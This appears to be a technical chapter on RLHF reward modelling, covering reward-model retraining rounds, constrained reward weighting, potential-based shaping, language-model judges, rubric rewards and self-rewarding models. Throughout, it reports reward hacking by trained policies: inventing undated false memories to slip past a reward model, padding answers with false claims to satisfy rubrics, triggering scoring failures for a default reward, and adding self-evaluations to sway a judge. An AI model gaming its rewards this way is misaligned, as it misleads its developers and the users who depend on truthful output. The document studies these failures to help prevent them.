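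Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran such rounds at Anthropic about once a week. They had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and suspected that the data contained too few good responses. In each round, they collected comparisons from crowdworkers using their best policy and added them to the old ones. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy, rather than continuing to train the previous policy.

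Retraining the reward model works better with a mix of old and new comparisons. In the letter example, a developer who retrained only on the latest 300-word letters would get a reward of −2 points per hundred words. The policy would then shorten its letters to 100 words, the next reward model would again add 2 points per hundred words, and the length could swing back and forth indefinitely. With equal numbers of short and long letters, the simple model's best fit is about zero points per hundred words, which at least stops the swings. A more flexible model could learn that 200 words is best.

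Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and comparisons between near-identical responses provide little information about people's preferences. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by giving crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and points in training.

The final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of held-out choices between responses from the early models. Its accuracy was 70% for responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% for responses from the policies trained in rounds. Its training data included comparisons of all three kinds, so the drop doesn't mean that the reward model was out of date. Bai and colleagues think accuracy fell because better responses are harder to tell apart.

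They also ran a controlled test of two policies with otherwise identical settings. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early responses, and the other from the same number split evenly among the three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. More data can't explain the result, though it comes from only one pair of training runs. Each policy trained against one fixed reward model from start to finish, so the test supports using the mixed data but doesn't show whether changing the reward during a run helps.

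New rounds of data collection repeat any gap in the raters' instructions. To find the model's weaknesses, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful response when collecting data on harmful requests. The comparisons showed what to avoid, but beyond the first turn of a conversation they contained little information about how to reply thoughtfully to a dangerous request. Collecting more of these comparisons every week would not have filled that gap, and the team planned to ask for the best response instead.

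### Training the policy and reward model together

Some methods update the reward model continually during reinforcement learning, without waiting for new human judgments. *Cooper* (2025) does this for questions with checkable answers. A fixed rule compares the policy's answer with the known one, and the answers it accepts are nearly always correct. Cooper uses these accepted answers to keep training the reward model alongside the policy. The reward model can score answers that the rule can't parse, and the updates give the policy less time to exploit any particular error. The paper reports less reward hacking and better overall results than with a fixed reward model.

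Cooper works because the rule gives the reward model information that doesn't depend on either network. No such rule exists for judging a letter of condolence, and adversarial methods try to work without one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes APO, a method that alternates between training the reward model and the policy, with opposing goals. The reward model has to adapt to the policy's current outputs without new human labels at every step.

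The survey warns that the policy and reward model can also settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see. For example, a reward model for letters might learn to penalise invented memories that mention a date, and the policy might respond by inventing memories without dates. Both networks would then stop changing and the training curves would look stable, so only somebody who knows the facts could tell that the letters were still false.

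### Changing the weights of several rewards

When training uses several rewards, the developer can change their balance without retraining any of them. Bai and colleagues did this by hand after some of their early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Refusing is easier to learn than helping, so the policy's harmlessness scores had risen to the extreme top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to improve. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

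Constrained RLHF automates such adjustments. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes and adapts it. The developer first finds the score beyond which a reward stops tracking quality. The 2025 paper finds this score by training policies without a KL penalty and comparing their reward scores with the scores a stronger "gold" reward model gives them. The developer then trains the policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the starting policy π₀.

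With two rewards, let J₁ and J₂ be the policy's average scores and c₁ and c₂ the targets. The problem becomes

$$\min_{\lambda_1,\lambda_2}\;\max_{\pi}\;\;-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\lambda_1\big(J_1(\pi)-c_1\big)+\lambda_2\big(J_2(\pi)-c_2\big)$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of the two rewards. The policy trains on the weighted rewards as usual. After each update, the algorithm changes the weights:

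$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\lambda_i+\eta\,\big(c_i-J_i\big)$$

A reward below its target gains weight and one above its target loses weight, at a speed set by η.

Suppose the rewards measure helpfulness and warmth. Among the starting policy's responses, both scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The best policy for given weights then has average scores of

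$$J_1=\lambda_1+0.5\,\lambda_2,\qquad J_2=0.5\,\lambda_1+\lambda_2$$

Suppose the targets are 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for warmth, because warmer responses than that start to sound false. Both weights start at zero, and η is 0.5. After one step the weights are 1 and 0.25, which gives average scores of 1.13 and 0.75. Warmth is already above its target because more helpful responses also tend to be warmer, so its weight falls. The weights eventually settle at 2.33 and −0.67. The final reward slightly penalises warmth to offset the extra warmth that comes with helpfulness. A developer choosing fixed weights by intuition would be unlikely to make one negative.

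The method depends on good targets. To find them, the developer has to deliberately over-optimise some policies and have people or a much better reward model judge the results. With two rewards, the right target for one may depend on the level of the other, so testing each separately may not be enough.

Other methods set the weights according to how capable the policy has become. Bahrpeyma describes Reward Training Wheels, a 2025 method in which a second learner, the teacher, adjusts the weights of auxiliary rewards as the student improves. It outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle. Capability is easier to measure in robots than in chatbots, because the system can check directly whether the vehicle arrived.

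### Learning how far to trust an added reward

When the true reward is available but rare, an algorithm can test whether an added reward is helping. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from the observation that designers often translate their knowledge into numbers badly. Their method multiplies the designer's added reward f by a learned weight z that can differ between states and actions:

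$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

An inner loop trains the policy on the combined reward r̃. An outer loop adjusts the weight's parameters φ to raise the true reward r that the resulting policy earns. Researchers call this bi-level optimisation.

The outer loop has to know how a change in the weight would change the policy. One of the three methods in the paper looks at a single policy update. In the simplest case, with one weight z for all situations, the update is

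$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,(g+z\,g_f)$$

where g is the direction that raises the true reward and g_f the direction that raises the added one. The effect of z on the true reward after the update is

$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{dz}=\alpha\,\nabla J(\theta')\cdot g_f$$

The weight therefore rises when the added reward pushes the policy toward higher true reward, and falls when it pushes the policy toward lower true reward. The second method also tracks the effects of earlier updates. The third gives the policy the weight as an input, which makes the policy's response to the weight easy to calculate.

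The clearest experiments used a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The true reward is −1 if the pole falls and 0 otherwise. When given an extra reward for pushing in the right direction, all the shaping methods did well, including simply adding it to the true reward. In the version with discrete actions, they came close to 200 steps, compared with 170 without the extra reward.

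Hu and colleagues then reversed the added reward, so that it punished the correct push. Simply adding it kept performance low throughout training. In the version with continuous control, one of the new methods reached 130 steps and the other two about 180, close to the result without any added reward. The learned weights had become negative, which turned the punishment back into a reward.

When the added reward was wrong everywhere, a single weight for all situations learned faster than any of the three methods. The more complex weights helped when the added reward was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for a pole leaning the other, and in a simulated hopping task where the added reward favoured gentle movements. In the hopping task, two of the methods reduced the force of the robot's movements, then increased it once gentleness proved unhelpful.

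These results come from 10 to 20 runs per test, which is more than most RLHF papers report. But in the continuous-control test with the reversed signal, the new methods did no better than ignoring the signal. Their advantage is that the designer doesn't have to know in advance whether the signal is good, but they require access to a true reward throughout training.

### Potentials that change over time

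Two-level optimisation doesn't guarantee that the best policy for the combined reward is also best for the true one. The theorem on potential-based shaping gives that guarantee for a fixed potential, and Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to potentials that change at every step. As Bahrpeyma explains, the added reward has to pair the new potential on arrival with the old potential on departure:

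$$F_k(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s)$$

Here k counts the steps. The terms in between then cancel as they do for a fixed potential, so the sum over an episode again depends only on its ends:

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi_T(s_T)-\Phi_0(s_0)$$

The final term has to meet the same conditions as in fixed shaping.

A common shortcut breaks this pairing. The designer takes a fixed shaping term and multiplies it by a weight w that shrinks during training, so that the guidance fades out. With γ = 1, the sum is

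$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}w_k\big(\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=w_{T-1}\Phi(s_T)-w_0\Phi(s_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}(w_{k-1}-w_k)\,\Phi(s_k)$$

The last sum depends on the states the agent visits. If the weight is falling, the agent earns extra reward for being in high-potential states, whether or not it reaches the goal.

For example, a robot might step from a place with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back, while the weight falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.

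| Step | Fixed term times schedule | Weight inside the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | 1 × (10 − 0) = 10 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 × 0 = 5 |
| Back to the start | 0.5 × (0 − 10) = −5 | 0 × 0 − 0.5 × 10 = −5 |
| Total | 5 | 0 |

The shortcut pays the robot 5 points for going nowhere. The correct version, which is γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s), pays nothing.

This matters only if the weight changes during an episode. If it stays constant throughout each episode, wΦ is a smaller fixed potential, and the original theorem applies to each episode separately. A chatbot's episode is usually one response, so changing the weight between batches doesn't cause this problem. The potential of the finished response can still change the best policy, as it can with fixed shaping.

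Another difficulty arises when a system stores old steps and trains on them repeatedly. If the system updates the arrival potential of a stored step but keeps the old departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential gives a shaping term that is valid while the potential stays fixed, but the term changes at the next update, so the learner works on a series of different problems. Bahrpeyma couldn't confirm one recent claim of invariance for this reason. Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a vision-language model's preferences and recompute stored rewards, but it is unclear from their description which of the two procedures they use.

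A 2015 method was claimed to turn any advice into a changing potential without affecting the best policy, but researchers showed in 2020 that it could change that policy. In their tests, correcting this flaw removed much of the method's benefit. Their alternative leaves the reward alone and uses the advice to influence the choice of actions directly, reducing that influence to zero over time.

### Adding to a reward or replacing it

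Which guarantees can apply depends on whether a method adds to the reward or replaces it. Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review uses "dynamic reward shaping" only for methods that add a changing term to a task reward that stays in place. Hu and colleagues' method is of this kind. Retraining the reward model in RLHF replaces the reward, because the learned score is all that the policy receives from the task. A theorem about leaving the original reward's best policy unchanged then doesn't apply, because no original reward remains. The relevant test is whether the learned score still predicts people's preferences after the policy has changed, which requires new evidence.

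The review covers 21 methods that add to a reward, excluding those whose guarantees couldn't be verified. Six of the 21 choose or revise the added reward based on measured performance, but none of the six provably keeps the best policy exactly the same. One of them has a proof of convergence under its own assumptions, and the other five have no such proof. The methods with an exact guarantee all update the added reward from the learner's experience, for example from its estimates of how promising each state is.

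Bahrpeyma presents this as an observation about the reviewed papers, which weren't a systematic sample, and sees no reason why a method couldn't have both properties. An outer loop could choose the potential instead of the added reward. It could then make learning faster or slower but couldn't change which policy is best. That may be why few people have tried it, since many developers want an outer loop because they suspect that the reward is wrong. The guarantee about the best policy is exact, but the review cites work from 2023 that found settings where potential-based shaping made learning substantially worse.

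### What an outer loop can consult in RLHF

The cart's outer loop could check whether the pole had fallen. RLHF has no equivalent check, because developers use it when they can't write a reward function for the task. The reward model can't be used to check itself, since an outer loop that adjusted the reward to raise the reward model's own score would only speed up over-optimisation.

Developers therefore use a substitute, such as human judgements of the policy's latest responses or an independent evaluator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgements along with adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Outside language models, *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar substitute. It trains policies meant for unfamiliar environments. Its outer loop can't measure performance there directly,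 so it maximises performance in a set of validation environments.

A substitute becomes less reliable each time the outer loop uses it. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good settings of the reward weights and estimates each one's win rate from 750 human comparisons. The highest-scoring setting will look about 3.4 percentage points better than average by luck alone. Confirming the choice requires prompts and judgements that were not used to make it.

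Testing 20 settings this way takes 15,000 human comparisons, whereas the simulator computes the true reward without any. Those comparisons might be more useful as training data for the reward model. An outer loop with human judges therefore makes sense for a few numbers, such as the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, but much less for a weight that varies with every state.

*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats both reward shaping and RLHF as two-level problems, and points out that several policies can be equally good under the reward in the inner loop. If they differ on the outer goal, the developer needs a rule for choosing among them. Otherwise, the outer loop may credit the reward for a difference that arose by chance.

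### When to update and what to keep fixed

It is better to update the reward model when its predictions fail on the policy's current responses than on a fixed schedule, because the policy may change a lot in one week and hardly at all in the next. Accuracy alone can mislead, because it also falls when responses become better and harder to tell apart. Calibration is more informative. When the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of winning, people should choose it about 80% of the time. With 400 such pairs, the margin of error is about four points, so if people chose the predicted winner only 65% of the time, that would be a clear reason to retrain.

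Other warnings need no new labels. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy with only one of the two. The models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. This gap shows that the policy is exploiting errors specific to one model, but it can't reveal errors that both learned from the same raters. *InfoRM* (2024) instead calculates a warning indicator from the reward model's compressed internal representation of the responses. A developer could use either method to decide when to pay for human judgements.

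The reward should stay fixed within a round, so that changes in the score reflect changes in the policy. The test prompts and the raters' instructions should stay the same from one round to the next, or the developer won't know whether a change in results comes from the policy or the test. Each new reward model has its own arbitrary level and scale, so scoring the same few hundred responses with every version makes the scores easier to compare. If the training algorithm uses a critic, the critic needs time to adjust to the new reward model.

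If a developer makes each round's policy the reference for the next, the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change. In the earlier letter example with β = 0.5, one round raises the share of letters with an invented memory from 1% to 7%. If the reward model's error persists, five rounds raise it to more than 99%, the same as a single run with β = 0.1. The developer can prevent this accumulation by starting every round from the same model or by measuring the divergence from the original one.

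### Signs of instability

The easiest problem to recognise is policy behaviour that swings from one round to the next. If responses get longer after one update, shorter after the next and then longer again, the reward model is probably correcting the latest policy while forgetting what it learned from earlier ones. Keeping more of the old comparisons in the training data usually helps.

Automatic weights can also oscillate. In the example with helpfulness and warmth, the weights settled smoothly when η was 0.5. With η = 1.5, any error in the combined score of the two rewards would change sign and grow by 25% at every step, even if the policy adapted perfectly each time. If the weights instead keep growing in one direction, that suggests no policy can meet all the targets at once.

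A developer who uses an outer loop should repeat the run from different random starting points. If an added reward gets a positive weight in one run and a negative weight in another, the loop is probably fitting noise.

Joint training can also fail while every curve looks smooth. The reward model and the policy stop changing, the score stays high, and the responses become more and more alike. If people don't choose the new responses over the original policy's more often than before, the two networks have adapted to each other rather than to human preferences. The developer should then return to the last version that people preferred and collect new judgements before continuing training.

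## Using language models to estimate the reward

Updating a reward model requires new judgements, which people supply slowly. A language model can compare two responses in seconds, so developers often use one in place of a human rater. Human preferences still affect its judgements, because it learned from human writing, has usually gone through RLHF, and follows instructions or criteria that people wrote. But no person has compared these particular responses, so the developer needs evidence that the model's judgements match what people would have chosen.

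### AI comparisons

The simplest approach replaces only the human rater in the standard pipeline with a language model. Anthropic did this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which Bahrpeyma groups with RLHF as a method that replaces the task reward. A language model read two responses and a written principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful one, and chose between them. Anthropic used the model's comparisons for harmlessness and human comparisons for helpfulness. The approach became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

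Anyone can read the principle, whereas a human rater's reasons are usually not recorded. It is less clear how the model will apply the principle. In the headache example, the model could apply "less harmful" against answer B, because its list of symptoms frightens the patient, or against answer A, because it approves of the ibuprofen.

AI comparisons also depend on the order of the responses, as in Jha's tests. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two small models for the probability that the second of two responses was better, then swapped the responses and asked again. Gemma-2-9B picked the same winner both times on 73% of pairs, and Qwen-2.5-7B on only 50%.

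Averaging the two answers removes much of this bias. If a model gives 0.7 to whichever response comes second, its two estimates for the same response are 0.7 and 0.3. The average is 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference. However, asking twice doubles the computation, and averaging doesn't remove biases that are unrelated to order, such as a bias towards long responses.

### Predicting how opinion splits

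A judge that only names a winner can match the majority at best. Li and colleagues wanted judges that could distinguish a 55–45 split from a 95–5 one, so they trained the same two models to predict the share of votes. The judge states a probability p that the second response is better. The researchers then compare p with a single vote y, which is 1 if the voter chose that response and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning uses the reward

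$$R=1-(p-y)^2$$

This is known as the Brier reward. Suppose 73% of people prefer the second response. A judge that always answers 1 earns 0.73 on average, and one that always answers 0.5 earns 0.75. One that answers 0.73, the true share, earns 0.80, the highest possible average. As with the Bradley–Terry loss, the judge therefore does best by reporting the true share, even though it trains on only one vote per pair.

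The table compares this method with three others. Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds by one constant fitted to other votes. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted share and the share among ten votes.

| Method | Gemma, error | Gemma, same winner after swap | Qwen, error | Qwen, same winner after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a probability | 0.126 | 73% | 0.182 | 50% |
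| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80% | 0.117 | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on shares of ten votes | 0.097 | 84% | 0.114 | 83% |
| Brier reward on single votes | 0.076 | 89% | 0.089 | 90% |

Both trained versions used 50,000 votes. One vote on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of prompts, but the two versions also used different training methods. Temperature scaling takes much less compute than either and came close on Gemma, where its calibration error was slightly lower than the Brier-trained judge's.

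All of these votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than people, with a randomly chosen persona in the prompt each time. The personas may vary less than real people do, or disagree about different things. The errors are also still large, as a squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Estimating each share from only ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of the squared error, so the typical miss would still be about 23 points when measured against the true share.

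The only test against human judgments used PandaLM, a set of 1,000 comparisons, each judged by three human experts. The Brier-trained Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But this test counts a 2–1 vote the same as a 3–0 vote, so it doesn't show whether the judge predicts the spread of human opinion. A better test would use the individual votes to check whether the judge's probabilities are calibrated.

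### Judgements written before the score

A generative reward model writes a judgement in words before it gives a score or a verdict. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called DeepSeek-GRM, based on the 27-billion-parameter language model Gemma 2. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes principles that suit the prompt, and critiques each response against those principles. It then scores each response from 1 to 10, and a program extracts the scores from the text. RM-R1, another reward model from 2025, also reasons before it judges.

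Training starts with sets of responses whose rankings are known. A language model writes several judgements of each set, and the researchers keep the judgements that give the best response the highest score. They discard sets that the model always judges correctly, since these are too easy. They also generate some judgements with the correct answer in the prompt, but the model then sometimes takes shortcuts in its critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. Next, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 if the best response gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. The reward depends only on the scores, so a judgement that reaches the right verdict for bad reasons gets the same reward as one that reaches it for good reasons.

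An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score every time, but a generative one can write many different judgements of the same responses, and the developer can add up the scores. Suppose four judgements give answer A scores of 7, 6, 8 and 7, and answer B scores of 7, 8, 8 and 7. The first judgement alone is a tie, but the totals favour B, 30 to 28. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model, the meta reward model, to predict which judgements are correct, and counted only the half it rated highest.

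The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a Bradley–Terry model that the researchers trained from the same base model on compatible data. The first DeepSeek-GRM row uses the model's most likely judgement.

| Reward model | Judgements | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | – | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 1 | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
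| DeepSeek-GRM | 32 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with meta reward model | 32 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The Bradley–Terry model did best on PPE Preference, which uses human votes, and on PPE Correctness, which has checkable answers. DeepSeek-GRM's higher average comes from the other two benchmarks. In this comparison, written judgements didn't help predict what people choose, even with 32 judgements per item.

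The benefit of extra judgements also depends on which single judgement they are compared with. Using 32 judgements added 3.1 points to the average of 67.9 for a single randomly sampled judgement, but only 1.1 points to the score of the most likely judgement. On RewardBench, 32 judgements made the model about as accurate as a version with 671 billion parameters. Long reasoning was less useful. On a sample of 300 items, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge trained with only the first stage. Repeated sampling can't correct an error that every judgement contains.

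The principles matter too, since DeepSeek-GRM's average fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them. In an earlier experiment on a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with principles it wrote itself, and 77.8 with principles that had led to correct verdicts. The researchers used the correct answers to select the last set, so the result shows how much good principles could help, but not how to find them for a new prompt.

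Newer work tries to check the reasons, reduce the computation or reuse the critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares a model's critique with the reasons people gave. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist and matches each claim in the critique to at most one item. If the critique makes six claims, the checklist has four items and three of them match fully, the score is 2 × 3/(6 + 4) = 0.6. A critique therefore loses points both for missing the warning about ibuprofen and for adding reasons that nobody gave. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to decide when a written chain of reasoning is worth the extra computation. *RationalRewards* (2026) applies written critiques to image generation, and its 8-billion-parameter model reportedly needs 10 to 20 times less training data than comparable ones. Using the critiques to revise the prompt can also improve an image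 without any training, and on several benchmarks this matched or beat reinforcement learning.

### Two answers under a weighted rubric

A rubric lists the criteria in advance and gives each one a weight. The judge then decides whether a response meets each criterion, which is a narrower question than how good the response is. If c_j is 1 when the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the weight, the reward is

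$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which describe mistakes to avoid, get 0.9. The table applies these weights to an invented rubric for the headache question.

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
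| Explains that frequent painkillers can prolong headaches | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Says that most recurring headaches are harmless | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests more sleep and water | Optional | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids approving of ibuprofen on most days | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Answer B clearly scores higher, and the developer can see why. The rubric also makes the earlier disagreement visible, because the patient might give reassurance more weight than the list of symptoms. The developer has to decide whose weights to use.

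The total depends on how strictly the judge applies each criterion. Answer A mentions ibuprofen, and a careless judge might count this as meeting the first criterion, which would raise its reward from 0.26 to 0.51. An answer that met all five criteria would score 1 even if it hid the warning among a thousand words and claimed that magnets cure headaches, because no criterion covers length or false cures.

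### Training with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. The models usually had a reference answer from the original dataset in place of an expert's advice. GPT-4o-mini then judged the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy as it trained with GRPO. In one version, a program added up the weights as in the formula. In another, called implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10.

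Implicit aggregation worked best overall. The researchers used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, to test how much the rubrics contributed. The table shows how policies trained on 3,500 prompts performed on 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 10 without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.7% |
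| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric alone and a reference answer alone helped about equally, and using both helped more. Model-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as human-written ones. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The criteria mattered more than their exact weights. The score was 37.2% with full rubrics, 37.2% without pitfalls (criteria that describe likely mistakes), and 38.8% without importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were too generic, because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

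*Writer-R1* (2026) uses rubrics for open-ended writing, which has fewer settled answers than medicine or science. A judge scores each criterion on its own scale and comments on it, and the reward is the total score divided by the maximum possible. When scoring fails, the response gets a default reward of 0.4, so a policy whose stories earn 0.3 would get a higher reward by writing something that makes the scoring fail.

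### Criteria met in letter only

A policy can exploit a judge's errors in applying a rubric, or gaps in the rubric even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two problems separately. They trained policies on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdicts were never used in training, then graded each response on the same criteria.

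Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated the weighted share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects. Consistent with this, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

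The errors fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, judges accepted a response that met only half of a two-part requirement, such as one that gave a warning without the reason for it. In the second, they credited a claim that the response only implied. In the third, they accepted a passage on the right topic that never made the required point. Crediting Answer A's mention of ibuprofen would be an example.

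A better judge doesn't help when the rubric omits something important. Three reference models compared the medical policy's responses before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

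This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and under 9% for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so the policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, each setting had one training run, and the reference judges were also language models. Having people compare the same responses without a rubric would test the result more directly.

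Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how probable the same responses would be without it. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the policy learns what the rubrics reward. In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the reference models' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising until the end. But the gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubrics, so it can't be used to detect problems the rubrics don't cover.

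### Changing the rubric during training

Even a good rubric can stop being useful as the policy improves, because fixed criteria can stop distinguishing between responses (*RARE*, 2026). Under GRPO, if all 16 responses to a prompt list the urgent symptoms, the criterion for listing them adds the same amount to every reward, and subtracting the average removes it. Only criteria that some responses meet and others fail affect training.

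Several methods therefore generate new criteria from the differences between the policy's latest responses. *MetaRubric* (2026) changes the weights of groups of criteria and revises criteria when the policy makes mistakes, while trying to preserve the original rubric's requirements. Without that constraint, a model that keeps rewriting the rubric could gradually replace the standard that people approved. A developer could have a doctor review each new medical criterion, which takes much less time than reviewing every response.

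*Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the criteria but omits a random subset at each step, the same subset for all responses to a prompt. This is meant to stop a policy from earning credit everywhere with a template, such as a neat bulleted summary that counts as "well organised" whatever its content. But random omission doesn't change the average reward when the criteria have equal weights. If a response meets four of five criteria and one is dropped at random, it scores 1 a fifth of the time and 0.75 otherwise, which averages to the original 0.8. The template therefore still earns as much on average, and any benefit must come from how the variation affects learning.

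### Reward functions written as code

A language model can write the reward function for a simulated robot. A person describes the task, and the model writes a program that calculates a reward from quantities such as the positions of the robot's hand and a cube. The program then runs at every step of reinforcement learning, so the language model doesn't have to judge each movement.

In *LARG², Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write reward functions for a simulated robot arm. The prompt described the environment and the task, specified the function's inputs and outputs, and listed common errors to avoid. People had already written the parts of the reward that every task shared, such as a bonus for lifting an object and a penalty for using many actions. If the code crashed, the system sent the error message back to the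 model to correct. The model then wrote a test of whether the reward was positive or negative in the right situations.

In one experiment, the model wrote functions to choose target positions for objects in 32 tasks, such as arranging three cubes in a right-angled triangle. The researchers report that 87.5% of the functions passed validation and gave the robot usable targets. Most failures came from targets beyond the arm's reach. The model also wrote reward functions that successfully trained policies for other manipulation tasks.

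Reward code written by a language model can run without errors and still reward the wrong thing. If the task is to put a cube in a box, a program that rewards closeness to the box might give a high reward for holding the cube against the outside wall. A test written by the same model may miss this error if the test repeats it.

Eureka (2023) uses training runs to guard against such mistakes. The language model writes several candidate reward functions, and the system trains a separate policy on each and measures how well that policy performs the task. It then asks the model to improve the best candidate. Text2Reward also revises its programs after evaluation. Bahrpeyma classifies both as methods that choose rewards by their results and offer no guarantee about the best policy.

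This kind of selection can require many training runs. Sixteen candidates in each of five rounds would take 80. It also needs a reliable measure of success, such as whether the cube ended up in the box. If the measure also counts a cube leaning against the wall as a success, selection will favour programs that exploit this error. The only available measure for a letter of condolence is another judgement, so reward code is of little use there.

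### Models that grade their own responses

A self-rewarding model writes responses, judges them, and trains on its own judgements. This needs no other model, and the judge can improve along with the policy. It can work when recognising a good response is easier than writing one. For example, a model may often leave out a warning about ibuprofen when it answers a patient but identify the omission when it judges the answer.

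When the same model writes answers and scores them, a mistaken belief can affect both. Suppose a model says that daily ibuprofen is safe in 60% of its answers and warns against it in the other 40%, and its judgements reflect the same uncertainty, with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 for the two kinds of answer. With a KL penalty weight of 0.2, the best policy under the usual formula makes the false claim 80% of the time. If this policy becomes both the judge and the reference policy for another round, the share rises to about 99%.

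If the model starts with the true claim in 60% of its answers, the same process raises that share to 99%. Self-rewarding can therefore increase average accuracy while making the remaining mistakes more frequent and more confident. The model's own scores rise in both cases, so only an outside check can distinguish them. Mahmoud and colleagues cite the concern that gains under a self-graded rubric may not appear when a stronger judge does the grading. They also describe earlier work in which policies added long evaluations of their own answers to influence a separate judge.

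### Cost, consistency and shared errors

The main argument for model judges is that they can judge far more responses than people can. Li and colleagues, for example, collected about 110,000 votes from Gemini. However, Mahmoud and colleagues say that weaker judges remain common partly because strong ones cost much more to run, and their results show how much a weak judge can distort training. Generating 32 judgements per item also takes far more compute than one pass through an ordinary reward model.

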